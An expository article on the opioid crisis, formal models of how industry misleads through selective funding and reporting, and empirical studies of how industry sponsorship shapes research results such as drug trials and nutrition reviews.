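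In May 2019 two members of Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, accused Purdue of influencing both documents. They pointed to claims that matched the company's marketing and to contributors from organisations it had funded. This evidence was circumstantial, and the same overlap in people and language would be expected if the experts sincerely agreed with the company. The World Health Organization withdrew both documents that year, citing new scientific evidence and the concerns about conflicts of interest.

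Specialists in palliative care reasonably objected that the withdrawal could hurt patients in countries with hardly any morphine. A *Lancet* commission had calculated in 2017 that low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes of the roughly 300 tonnes of opioids, measured as morphine, distributed worldwide each year. American doctors were prescribing too many opioids while much of the world had far too few, so a single global message that fears of opioids were exaggerated suited only the countries with a shortage.

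### How the agreement came apart

Dissent appeared in leading journals fairly early. In 2003 Jane Ballantyne and Jianren Mao warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that prolonged treatment at high doses might be neither safe nor effective. Death records later provided evidence that was harder to dismiss. In 2011 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that sales of opioid painkillers had quadrupled since 1999 and that overdose deaths involving them had risen nearly as fast. From 1999 to 2015, prescription opioids killed more than 183,000 Americans.

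Many of those who died had taken pills prescribed for someone else, so two trends that rise together do not prove that patients were becoming addicted. Studies of patients gave more direct evidence. A 2015 review in the journal *Pain* estimated that 8% to 12% of people who took opioids for chronic pain became addicted. Even 8% is more than 200 times the rate in the 1980 letter, although the two papers describe different patients and define addiction differently.

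Nobody had established that long-term treatment worked, either. Another review that year, commissioned by a federal agency, looked for studies comparing opioids with no opioids for more than a year and found none that measured pain or function.

Erin Krebs and colleagues filled much of this gap in 2018 with the SPACE trial. They recruited 240 patients at Veterans Affairs clinics who had chronic back pain or arthritis pain in the hip or knee and were not already on long-term opioids. They randomly assigned half to opioids and half to non-opioid drugs, starting with ones such as paracetamol and ibuprofen. They adjusted each patient's drugs over 12 months to find what worked best.

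At the end of the trial, pain interfered with daily life about equally in the two groups, with average scores out of 10 of 3.4 for opioids and 3.3 for the other drugs. Pain was slightly worse on opioids, at 4.0 against 3.5, and those patients had about twice as many side effects. Patients knew which drugs they were taking, but that should have favored opioids if they expected the stronger drug to work better. The trial was too small to measure addiction well, most of the patients were men, and its results don't show how to treat people who have already taken opioids for years. Still, it was a fair test of the treatment that the doctrine had promoted, 22 years after the consensus statement.

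By then official advice had changed. In 2016 the CDC recommended trying other treatments before opioids for most chronic pain. It urged doctors to take care when prescribing more than the equivalent of 50 milligrams of morphine a day, and to either avoid going above 90 or carefully justify doing so.

### Purdue's guilty pleas and settlement

In 2007 a Purdue company and three senior executives pleaded guilty to federal charges that they had misled regulators, doctors and patients about OxyContin's addiction risk. Purdue kept selling the drug, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty to three more federal crimes, including paying kickbacks to doctors through its speaker programme. It had also paid Practice Fusion, a maker of electronic health records, to build a prompt that looked like neutral clinical software but steered doctors towards treatments including slow-release opioids.

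Thousands of lawsuits drove Purdue into bankruptcy in 2019. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have protected the Sacklers from future lawsuits without the consent of everyone who might sue. The replacement settlement is worth $7.4 billion, mostly from the family, whose members have denied wrongdoing. Purdue's business has passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma. Colliander reported in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (2026) that a bankruptcy judge refused in October 2026 to halt the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, whose proceeds will go towards the settlement.

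### What the advocates got right

The doctors who campaigned for more opioids were responding to a real problem. In 1973 two New York psychiatrists, Richard Marks and Edward Sachar, reported that nearly three-quarters of 37 hospital patients on narcotics were still in moderate or severe distress, partly because staff feared addiction and gave less than they could have. Surveys in the 1990s found that as many as 40% of cancer patients weren't getting opioids as the guidelines advised. Many advocates came from cancer care, where the drugs do a great deal of good. They wrongly assumed that what they had learned from dying patients would also apply to people who might take the drugs for 30 years.

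Defenders of prescribing also point out that illegal fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, causes most of the recent deaths. Charles, Abouhassan and colleagues (2022), in *Prescribing Narcotics for Pain*, cite more than 100,000 deaths from all drug overdoses in the year to April 2021, long after prescribing had begun to fall. Purdue did not sell illegal fentanyl, but its early marketing seems to have had lasting effects. The economist Abby Alpert and colleagues (2022) studied states that required doctors to file triplicate forms for opioids. Purdue had expected poor sales in those states and apparently marketed less there. In the years after OxyContin's launch, they received less than half as much of the drug per person as other states. Their overdose deaths grew more slowly for the next 20 years, despite starting at higher rates. The letter, the lectures and the consensus statement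 had reached doctors in every state, so the difference probably reflects local selling and supply more than national doctrine.

The reaction also did harm. State legislatures, insurers and pharmacies turned the CDC's cautions into fixed limits, and some doctors cut off patients who had been stable for years. A 2021 study of 113,618 long-term users found about 9 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 patients a year after doctors began reducing the dose, compared with 5 to 6 when they did not. The rate of mental health crises was roughly twice as high. Patients whose doctors reduced their doses may already have been at higher risk, so the reductions may not explain the whole difference. In 2022 the CDC removed the numerical limits from its main recommendations and warned against using the guideline as an inflexible standard.

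## How selective funding and reporting mislead without false data

The tobacco, lead, sugar and opioid companies misled people mostly by choosing which questions to fund and which true results to publicise. Philosophers and economists can't isolate the effect of those choices from historical records, so they have built models of honest scientific communities and added a company to see what changes.

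### Scientists who share their results

Most of these models are based on one that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998 and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied to science. In it, a group of doctors has an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works either slightly more often or slightly less often. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new treatment is better, and uses whichever treatment seems more promising. After each round of patients, the doctors use Bayes' rule to update on their own results and those of the colleagues in their network. They multiply the odds that the new treatment is better by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence.

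Suppose the new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time, and a doctor treats ten patients and sees six recover. Four of the successes cancel the four failures, just as opposing votes cancel among experts who are each right 60% of the time. Each of the two remaining successes multiplies the odds that the treatment works 60% of the time by 1.5, so together they multiply those odds by 2.25.

The group usually finds the better treatment, but not always. Doctors who prefer the old treatment learn nothing new about the new one. If everyone abandons the new treatment after a run of unlucky early results, no one collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

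### A company that passes on only true results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) added two kinds of participant to this model. Policymakers follow some of the scientists but run no studies, and they begin sceptical of the better option. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and forwards to the policymakers only those that favour the worse option. The propagandist invents no results and does not influence the scientists. Yet in many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99% confident of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

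The same arithmetic applies to a harmful product. Suppose it causes harm in 60% of trials, while the rival hypothesis is that it does so in 40%. Scientists honestly run 100 studies of ten trials each. By chance, about 17 of these studies will have four harms or fewer and so favor the rival hypothesis. A single study with exactly four harms multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis by 4/9, because it has two more harmless trials than harmful ones.

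About 11 of the 17 misleading studies will be of this kind. If a company shows a reader ten of them and the reader takes them at face value, the reader's odds on the higher figure, which is the true one, fall by a factor of more than 3,000. Someone who began 99% sure of the higher figure would end up about 97% sure of the lower one. All 100 studies together would contain about 600 trials with harm and 400 without, which is overwhelming evidence for the higher figure.

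The reader can avoid this mistake without seeing the other studies. A reader who knows that scientists ran 100 studies, and that the company shows every favorable one, should expect to see about 17 if the higher figure is true and about 63 if the lower one is. Seeing 17 is then very strong evidence of harm, even though each of those studies alone is evidence against it. If the company would show only ten studies however many were favorable, seeing them should hardly change the reader's opinion, because the company could almost certainly find ten under either hypothesis. The reader needs to know how many studies were run, and scientists can make that number public by registering each study before it starts.

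### What makes a policymaker easier to mislead

Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist over what a policymaker believes. In the harm example, an average ten-trial study has six harms and four harmless trials, a surplus of two in favour of the truth. The company can't use most studies, but averaged over all of them, it still has a surplus of about 0.47 harmless trials per study to pass on, or 47 each round with 100 scientists. A policymaker therefore has to hear directly from at least 24 scientists, for a surplus of 48 harms, to move towards the truth on average.

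The balance depends heavily on the size of the effect and of the studies:

| True rate of harm (rival hypothesis) | Trials per study | Studies pointing the wrong way | Share of scientists a policymaker must hear from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (45%) | 10 | 26% | 79% |
| 55% (45%) | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 60% (40%) | 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 60% (40%) | 50 | 6% | 2% |

In the simulations, policymakers did better when they followed more scientists, when the two options differed more, and when each study was larger. With large enough studies, the propagandist had almost no influence, because very few studies pointed the wrong way.

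Adding scientists often helped the propagandist. A policymaker with limited time may follow the same ten scientists even as the field grows, while the propagandist can search the whole field. In the example with a 60% rate and ten-trial studies, a policymaker who follows ten scientists moves towards the truth in a field of 40 but away from it in a field of 50. Weatherall and colleagues also tried dividing a fixed budget of 100 data points per round among different numbers of scientists. Policymakers were well informed when the budget was spent on a few large studies, but open to deception when it was spread over many small ones.

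Slow debate can also help the propagandist. Zollman found that scientists who share less sometimes do better, because they don't all abandon a good idea after one run of bad luck. But if the propagandist is influencing policymakers more than the scientists are, each further round of debate moves policymakers further from the truth.

The model exaggerates the danger by letting a policymaker count a misleading result twice, once from the scientist who produced it and again from the propagandist. Without double counting, the 24% in the table falls to about 19%. When Weatherall and colleagues removed double counting from their simulations, the propagandist became weaker, especially against policymakers who followed many scientists, but the overall pattern remained.

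### Small studies and balanced journalists

A company can also pay for its own studies and publish only the ones it likes. Suppose it can afford 1,000 trials of the product that causes harm 60% of the time. One large study would almost certainly reveal the harm, leaving the company with nothing to publish. If it instead ran 1,000 studies of one trial each, about 400 would show no harm, and it could publish only those. No journal would accept studies that small, but the company still does best with the smallest studies it can publish.

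In this version of the model, more independent scientists always helped the policymakers, because the company no longer used the scientists' own misleading results. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that forwarding other people's results is often the better strategy for a company, particularly when the field is large and the problem is difficult. It costs less, carries less risk, and doesn't leave the company's name on the research.

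Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to when they try to give balanced coverage, which the US Federal Communications Commission required of broadcasters on controversial public issues from 1949 to 1987. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result from each side every round. Policymakers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, because results that point the right way are stronger on average. But they moved more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. In the example with a 60% rate and ten-trial studies, one result from each side provides about a quarter as much evidence as two random ones.

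### A scientist who never updates

A company may also want to mislead the scientists themselves. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) adds to Zollman's model a scientist who never changes position and keeps sharing data that tend to favour the wrong option. The honest scientists treat these data as ordinary evidence, so the community never settles on the truth.

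In this model, honest scientists do better when they share more with each other. They can also learn to ignore a colleague whose results are too improbable, which is easier when studies are large. If harm occurs in about 60% of trials, nearly all honest studies of 1,000 trials will find a rate between 57% and 63%, so a colleague who keeps reporting 45% will stand out. In ten-trial studies, honest scientists will often find harm in only four or five trials, so the biased colleague is much harder to spot.

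Comparing results in this way can expose someone whose data differ from everyone else's, but it is less useful if a company has changed what counts as a normal result.

### Industrial selection and the heart drugs

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, modelled a process they named industrial selection. A company finds scientists whose honest methods already favour its product and funds them, so it doesn't have to change anyone's mind. They based the model on drugs for irregular heartbeats.

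In the 1970s, doctors knew that an irregular heartbeat preceded most fatal heart attacks, and that certain drugs could suppress it. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing it might save lives, but warned in 1979 that the drugs sometimes made the problem worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group tested drugs by whether patients survived. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, tested them by whether they suppressed irregular beats. This was a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. It took days or weeks to measure, while survival took years and cost far more.

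Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, where one speaker argued that measuring cardiac deaths was "unreasonably expensive". When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Scientists who kept using the convenient method published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, researchers without industry funding were using it too.

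Holman and Bruner found that Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry. The companies had chosen him because he already favored those methods, so he could honestly say that their money had not changed his views.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the assumption behind the surrogate. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so by the usual measure the treatment was working in all of them. The investigators then randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo. They stopped testing two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. According to Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The trial's 1991 report attributes 43 of the deaths on the drugs to irregular heartbeats, which the drugs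 were supposed to prevent, compared with 16 on placebo.

Doctors had prescribed such drugs widely, and Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people or more. The index entry for *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) records that the US Public Health Service supported the trial. Several industry-funded researchers played leading roles in it, so they were evidently willing to test their own assumption once someone funded the work.

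To see whether selection alone could mislead a field, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 scientists comparing a drug with no treatment, where the drug is actually worse. The scientists use different methods, so the drug looks better in some laboratories than in others. A company pays for extra trials by the scientists whose methods make the drug look better. Over time scientists leave, and each newcomer learns the methods of a scientist already in the field, most often a productive one. The more the company spent, the less often the community concluded that the drug was worse.

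Suppose each of the 20 scientists runs 75 trials per round, and five use a method that makes the drug look better than it is. If the company pays each of the five for 100 extra trials per round, they run 875 of the community's 2,000 trials, or about 44%. They are a quarter of the scientists, but they therefore train about 44% of the newcomers. If the company also funds everyone who learns the method, scientists who use it will make up about 64% of the field after two complete turnovers of staff and 81% after three.

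In the simulations, communities with varied methods often reached the wrong answer even with no company involved, because some methods were misleading from the start. A quick, cheap measure of heart drugs might also have spread without the companies, since it let every researcher publish sooner. The cancelled contracts and the choice of chairman show that the companies helped it spread, but not how much difference they made.

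A public agency that funds the best researchers can make the problem worse. In the simulations, an agency that supported the most productive scientists gave extra money to those who were productive because a company had already paid them. Results improved considerably when the agency ignored industry-funded work in judging productivity. Holman and Bruner expect this rule to be unpopular, and it would disadvantage good scientists who had taken company money. But nobody was hiding anything in this case, so the usual safeguards, such as freedom to publish and protection for whistle-blowers, would not have helped much.

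### When companies stop paying for doubt

The economists Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, asked how much a company should spend on doubt if it cares only about profit. In their model, a government limits pollution according to how harmful citizens think it is. The company can buy reports saying that the pollution is harmless, at a fixed price each, and citizens mistake these for independent science. If scientists' odds that the pollution is harmful are p/(1 − p), the citizens' odds after m reports are:

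citizens' odds = [p / (1 − p)] / λ^m

Here λ is the likelihood ratio that citizens attach to one report. In Bramoullé and Orset's main illustration, a study is right 64.7% of the time, so λ is 0.647/0.353, or about 1.8. With the costs and benefits they chose, the company does best to keep citizens' confidence in the harm at 30%. That takes about 1.4 reports when scientists are 50% sure of the harm (the model allows fractions), five when they are 90% sure and seven when they are 97% sure. Above 97%, the company stops buying reports, and citizens' confidence jumps from 30% to 97%.

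The company stops because each increase in scientists' confidence takes more reports to offset, while the profit from weak regulation is limited. Until then, it spends more the closer scientists are to agreement. Citizens in this illustration are as doubtful when scientists are 95% sure as when they are 50% sure, so we may learn very little about the state of the evidence from public doubt.

Bramoullé and Orset say the model can explain why the tobacco industry suddenly changed its position. But the timing doesn't fit well, because the cigarette companies didn't change their position until more than thirty years after the scientific consensus of 1964. They may have feared that admitting the harm would lose them lawsuits, a cost the model leaves out.

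In the model, a government that wants citizens to feel safe may also fund research because the results give the company more opportunity to reassure them. An independent agency does better by funding almost no research if harm seems unlikely at the outset, and far more than would otherwise be worthwhile if harm seems likely, so that scientists become too certain for the company to resist. In an example where scientists begin 90% sure of harm, society achieves about 53% of the best possible welfare with an independent agency and about 10% without one. These percentages depend on the chosen costs and are not estimates for any real industry.

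### How far to trust the models

Results from such simple models can disappear when the settings change. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) re-examined Zollman's finding that scientists who share less are more likely to reach the truth. Zollman had assumed that the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. When ten scientists each ran 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of sharing less fell below two percentage points if the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that these models can show what might happen in real communities, and so what is worth investigating, but that nobody knows which settings match which communities.

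They did not test the propagandist model, but it is also sensitive to its settings, as the table shows. Selective sharing should work well when effects are small and studies are weak, as with second-hand smoke. It should work poorly for smoking, which raises the risk of lung cancer so much that few sound studies would point the other way. Cigarette companies still prolonged doubt about smoking, partly by promoting research on other causes of cancer. For example, Weatherall and colleagues note that the industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound work showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. A model in which everyone studies a single question can't represent this tactic, and Bramoullé and Orset acknowledge that theirs leaves it out.

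The models also depend on naive readers. Weatherall and colleagues describe their policymakers as updating rationally on all the available evidence, but the policymakers ignore the fact that an interested party chose what they saw. Readers who accounted for this selection would be much harder to fool, as the example of the 100 studies shows. In practice, readers often don't know that a company selected the studies, or how many it had to choose from.

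General distrust is a poor substitute for that knowledge. In simulations described in *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), scientists who discounted evidence from their neighbours took longer to reach the truth. Weatherall and O'Connor found earlier that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can split a community into permanently opposed camps.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and Bergstrom, 2025) examines technology companies' influence on research. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates a related problem, in which scientists choose between two old theories of combustion. The phlogiston theory implies that a burning substance loses mass, and the oxygen theory that it gains mass. Eight scientists measured how much gas the substance absorbed, which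 both theories predict equally well, and eight measured the change in mass, which the theories predict differently. When the groups told each other only what they would expect to observe under each theory, the scientists who measured gas came to favour phlogiston, and those who measured mass came to favour oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen.

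The heart drug researchers were in a similar position, although the model includes no companies. Those who counted irregular beats could not learn from their own data whether the drugs saved lives. They would have had to rely on the judgment of colleagues who measured survival, and the companies were not paying for that research.

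## Measured effects of industry funding on results and conclusions

The simplest way to measure the funding effect is to collect studies on one subject, sort them by who paid, and count how many in each group favour the industry. In most fields where researchers have done this, industry-funded studies favoured the industry more often than other studies did. These counts don't show why, so later work has compared trials of the same drug funded by different sponsors and looked for trials that companies never published.

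### Second-hand smoke, soft drinks and meat

One of the widest gaps between industry-linked authors and others concerns second-hand smoke. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covered 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with tobacco industry ties had written 29 of them. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds of that conclusion were 88.4 times as high for authors with industry ties as for others. None of those four factors predicted the conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 16.4 to 476.5, so the estimate is imprecise, but even the lower end is a large difference.

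Reviewers of the same subject draw on largely the same published studies, so this gap must have come mostly from how the reviewers chose and interpreted those studies. The money need not have changed anyone's mind, since the companies could pick scientists who already had doubts, as they had with Clarence Cook Little.

*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the researchers classified the conclusions without knowing the sponsors, and a third classified the sponsors without knowing the conclusions. Of the 35 studies that tested a drink's effects directly, industry had fully funded 16, and none of those reached an unfavourable conclusion. Seven of the other 19 reached one, according to the counts in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine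 the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007). Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high with full industry funding (confidence interval 1.3 to 45.7). Nearly half of the 206 articles declared no funding source, so the comparison excludes them.

*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined an even smaller sample of 17 systematic reviews on whether sugary drinks cause weight gain, which reached 18 conclusions. Five of the six conclusions from authors with food industry ties were that the evidence did not establish a link, compared with two of the other 12. If the seven doubtful conclusions had been distributed at random among the 18, at least five would have landed in the group of six only about 1% of the time. The one review with a declared tie that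 did support a link was funded by an institute for water research, which had no obvious reason to defend sugary drinks.

Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledged that the independent reviewers, rather than the industry-funded ones, could have been biased. Later evidence counts against that, because the two largest and best trials in children supported the link between sugary drinks and weight gain.

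*Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* is more recent and much larger than the other counts, covering 500 studies of meat and health published from 2014 to 2023. Of the 63 studies with meat industry funding, 75% reached favourable conclusions, compared with 10% of the 367 with independent funding. Only one study with meat industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion. All 16 studies with an author from the industry were favourable.

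In the review, 54 of the 78 studies with any industry tie were favourable (69%), compared with 28 of the 323 without one (9%), so studies with ties were about eight times as likely to be favourable. The review reports that they were "16 times more likely", but that figure is an odds ratio of 16.4, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of percentages. The odds are the number of favourable studies divided by the number of others, which gives 2.25 with industry ties and 0.095 without. The ratio of these odds is about 24, which fell to 16.4 after adjustment for study design and quality scores.

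### Drug and device trials

Drug trials follow stricter rules than nutrition studies, and the gap between industry-funded and independent studies is narrower. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review of 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, combined earlier comparisons of the two. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable results (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies had favourable results, about 64% of industry-sponsored studies would.

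Standard quality checks did not explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or reported their planned outcomes. Industry-sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment (blinding). These checks mainly show whether a trial was a fair test of its own question. A trial can pass them all even if the company chose a weak treatment to compare against, or ran three similar trials and published only that one.

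Industry money is especially common in the trials that other researchers cite most. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, surveyed the 600 most cited trials of those years:

| Industry involvement | Trials | Share of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry funding | 409 | 68% |
| Industry funding only | 303 | 51% |
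| At least one author from industry | 354 | 59% |
| Industry staff took part in the analysis | 280 | 47% |
| Only industry staff did the analysis | 125 | 21% |

Of the 409 trials with industry funding, 364 (89%) favoured the sponsor's product. That figure is hard to interpret without a matching rate for trials that had no industry funding. Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*, report both rates for a similar group of 1,533 randomised trials in three leading medical journals from 2015 to 2019. The main result was positive in 82% of industry-funded trials and 54% of the others.

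Hughes and colleagues nevertheless warn against undervaluing industry trials. Those in their sample were more often blinded, and 78% had posted their results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, compared with 41% of the others. The gap may partly reflect the stricter legal duties on companies testing new drugs. The industry trials were slightly smaller, with a median of 557 patients against 648. Hughes and colleagues conclude that readers should judge a trial by its methods, not its funder. That is good advice about faults that are visible in a paper, but their sample included only published trials, so it could not show what went unpublished.

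### The same drugs under different sponsors

Most of the counts above, like Friedberg's comparison of cancer drug studies, leave open the possibility that companies simply test better drugs. Oostrom (2024) addressed this possibility in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing trials that tested the same two drugs against each other but had different sponsors.

Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, a rival to Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. All 17 trials compared the same two drugs, so a difference in the drugs' quality cannot explain why the results differed between the two groups of trials.

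Oostrom applied the same reasoning to 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its maker, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, compared with 31% on placebo. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was therefore 16 percentage points with the maker involved and 2 points without, a sponsorship effect of 14 points.

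Across the whole sample, a drug's average advantage over the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial was 0.35 standard deviations. The maker's involvement added 0.17, or 49% of that average. It also raised a drug's chance of being the best in its trial by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39%. Most of these effects came from the antidepressant trials. The sample had too few antipsychotic trials to show an effect by themselves.

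Oostrom found that companies fund more effective drugs and test them against weaker competitors, so a simple count mixes the effects of these choices with any bias. The 49% estimate excludes those effects because each comparison holds both drugs fixed. Companies also run more of the early trials, when a drug may look unusually good by luck, but the effect shrank by only 15% when Oostrom restricted the analysis to trials published after the drug's approval.

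The sponsorship effect rose to 83% of the average advantage when both trials had industry funding and only the company differed, compared with 39% in drug pairs that included trials without any industry sponsor. If company trials showed larger benefits because companies run trials better, the effect should have disappeared when both trials were industry-funded. Each company's trials tended to favour its own drug, and the conflicting results could not both be right.

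*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol drug, with another drug. Industry-funded trials as a group were not significantly more likely than the rest to favour the drug under test, which was usually the newer one. Among the 95 industry-funded trials, however, the odds of a favourable result were 20 times as high when that drug's maker funded the trial, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were 35 times as high. Both estimates are very imprecise. Readers need to know which company funded a trial, because rival companies' biases partly cancelled out when all industry-funded trials were grouped together, which hid the effect.

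Better blinding can't explain the statin results either. Adequately blinded trials were less likely to favour the drug under test, so industry's better blinding should have narrowed the gap between industry-funded trials and others.

Oostrom's comparison is still observational, since nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. Patients on placebo improved less often in the paroxetine trials that the drug's maker did not sponsor, so the patients in the two sets of trials probably differed. Subtracting the placebo result from the drug result removes any difference that affects both equally, but not one that affects only the response to the drug.

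### Where the gap arises

A sponsor can influence a study at any stage, from choosing the question to writing the conclusion, and the evidence is much stronger for some stages than for others.

Sponsors choose research questions that suit their own interests. In Lesser and colleagues' sample, every article funded entirely by industry was about a drink in which the sponsor had a commercial interest. This is natural and need not bias the answers. But none of these counts can measure the research that goes undone as a result, such as the food tests that dental researchers did not develop in the early 1970s.

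The choice of comparator has a more direct effect. Suppose half of patients improve on a new drug, half on the standard drug and 35% on placebo. A trial against placebo will show an advantage of 15 percentage points and a trial against the standard drug will show none, even if both are conducted honestly. Hughes and colleagues found that industry-funded trials used placebos more often. Regulators often want placebo trials, so using a placebo is not necessarily a trick, but it makes positive results more likely.

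Sponsors could also choose a dose or patients that put a rival treatment at a disadvantage. In 1996 an independent analysis found that the herbal remedy St John's wort worked better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics objected that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and even the herb's strongest supporters did not expect it to help such patients.

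Oostrom found little sign that such choices are systematic. Among trials comparing the same two drugs, those sponsored by a drug's maker were similar to the others in dose, length, size and severity of patients' illness. Differences in the recorded features of trials explained only about 4% of the sponsorship effect, though the uncertainty allows for up to 45%. The records also omit things that might matter, such as patients' other illnesses.

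The outcome a trial measures can also favour the product. Of the 192 statin trials, 189 used only surrogate endpoints, such as cholesterol levels, so they could not show directly which drug prevented more heart attacks. Hughes and colleagues also found that industry-funded trials used surrogate endpoints more often.

Much less is known about what happens while a trial is running. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors had entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor in only one. Control of the data gives a company the opportunity to influence the results but doesn't show that it did. Outsiders can rarely check. Among the 303 highly cited trials with only industry funding, Siena and colleagues found only one whose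 data were already available to others.

In 2001 researchers reported that paroxetine, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Paxil, worked in adolescents with major depression and was generally well tolerated. In 2015 other researchers re-analysed the original data and found that the drug was no better than placebo on any planned measure of benefit and had serious harms, including suicidal behaviour. One case cannot show how common such reversals are. Oostrom told Drug Discovery News, for its article *Sponsorship effect*, that manipulation of results could still explain part of the gap.

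### Unpublished trials

The evidence is strongest for selective publication. Oostrom had results from 77 trials that never appeared in journals. When a drug's maker was involved in a trial, the trial was much more likely to appear in a journal if the drug had done well. This link was weak for drugs whose makers were not involved.

Oostrom then estimated how far the sponsorship effect would fall if all the missing trials were available. Of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010, only 23% had results in the sample, which suggests that there are about four trials for every one that anyone can see. The answer depends heavily on how to fill in the rest:

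| Assumption about missing trials | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| The known unpublished trials are the only ones | 20% |
| Each known unpublished trial stands for four | about 50% |
| Every trial in the sample, published or not, stands for four | about 90% |

The last estimate counts each known unpublished trial 19 times and assumes that the unseen trials resemble those few. Selective publication therefore probably explains a large part of the effect, but the 90% is only a rough calculation.

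Regulators' files provide a more direct check because companies seeking approval for a drug must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not they publish them. The agency's files on 12 older antidepressants contained 74 trials, and *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 23 of them were unpublished. The drugs looked 32% more effective in the published trials than in all the trials together, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*.

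*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four antidepressants approved from 2008 to 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 trials that the FDA considered positive, but only seven of the other 15. The remaining eight were either unpublished or appeared in articles that made the result look positive, for example by leading with a different measurement.

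That is still much better than for the older drugs, where journals had accurately reported only 11% of the trials that were not positive. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. New rules probably helped. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials not registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results. The newer trials were also about three times as large, which, as in the propagandist model, leaves a company less to select from.

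Oostrom also found a smaller sponsorship effect after 2005 and in registered trials. The 49% is an average over trials dating back to the 1970s, so it probably overstates the effect in recent ones. The older trials still matter because doctors still prescribe drugs, such as Prozac, that regulators approved based on them.

### The wording of conclusions

Authors can also draw a stronger conclusion than their results support. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in industry-sponsored studies as in other studies. This estimate comes from only six papers, and the upper end of its confidence interval is 0.98, so the difference could be very small. Readers can check for an overstated conclusion by comparing it with the main result, but they can't do this for an unpublished trial.

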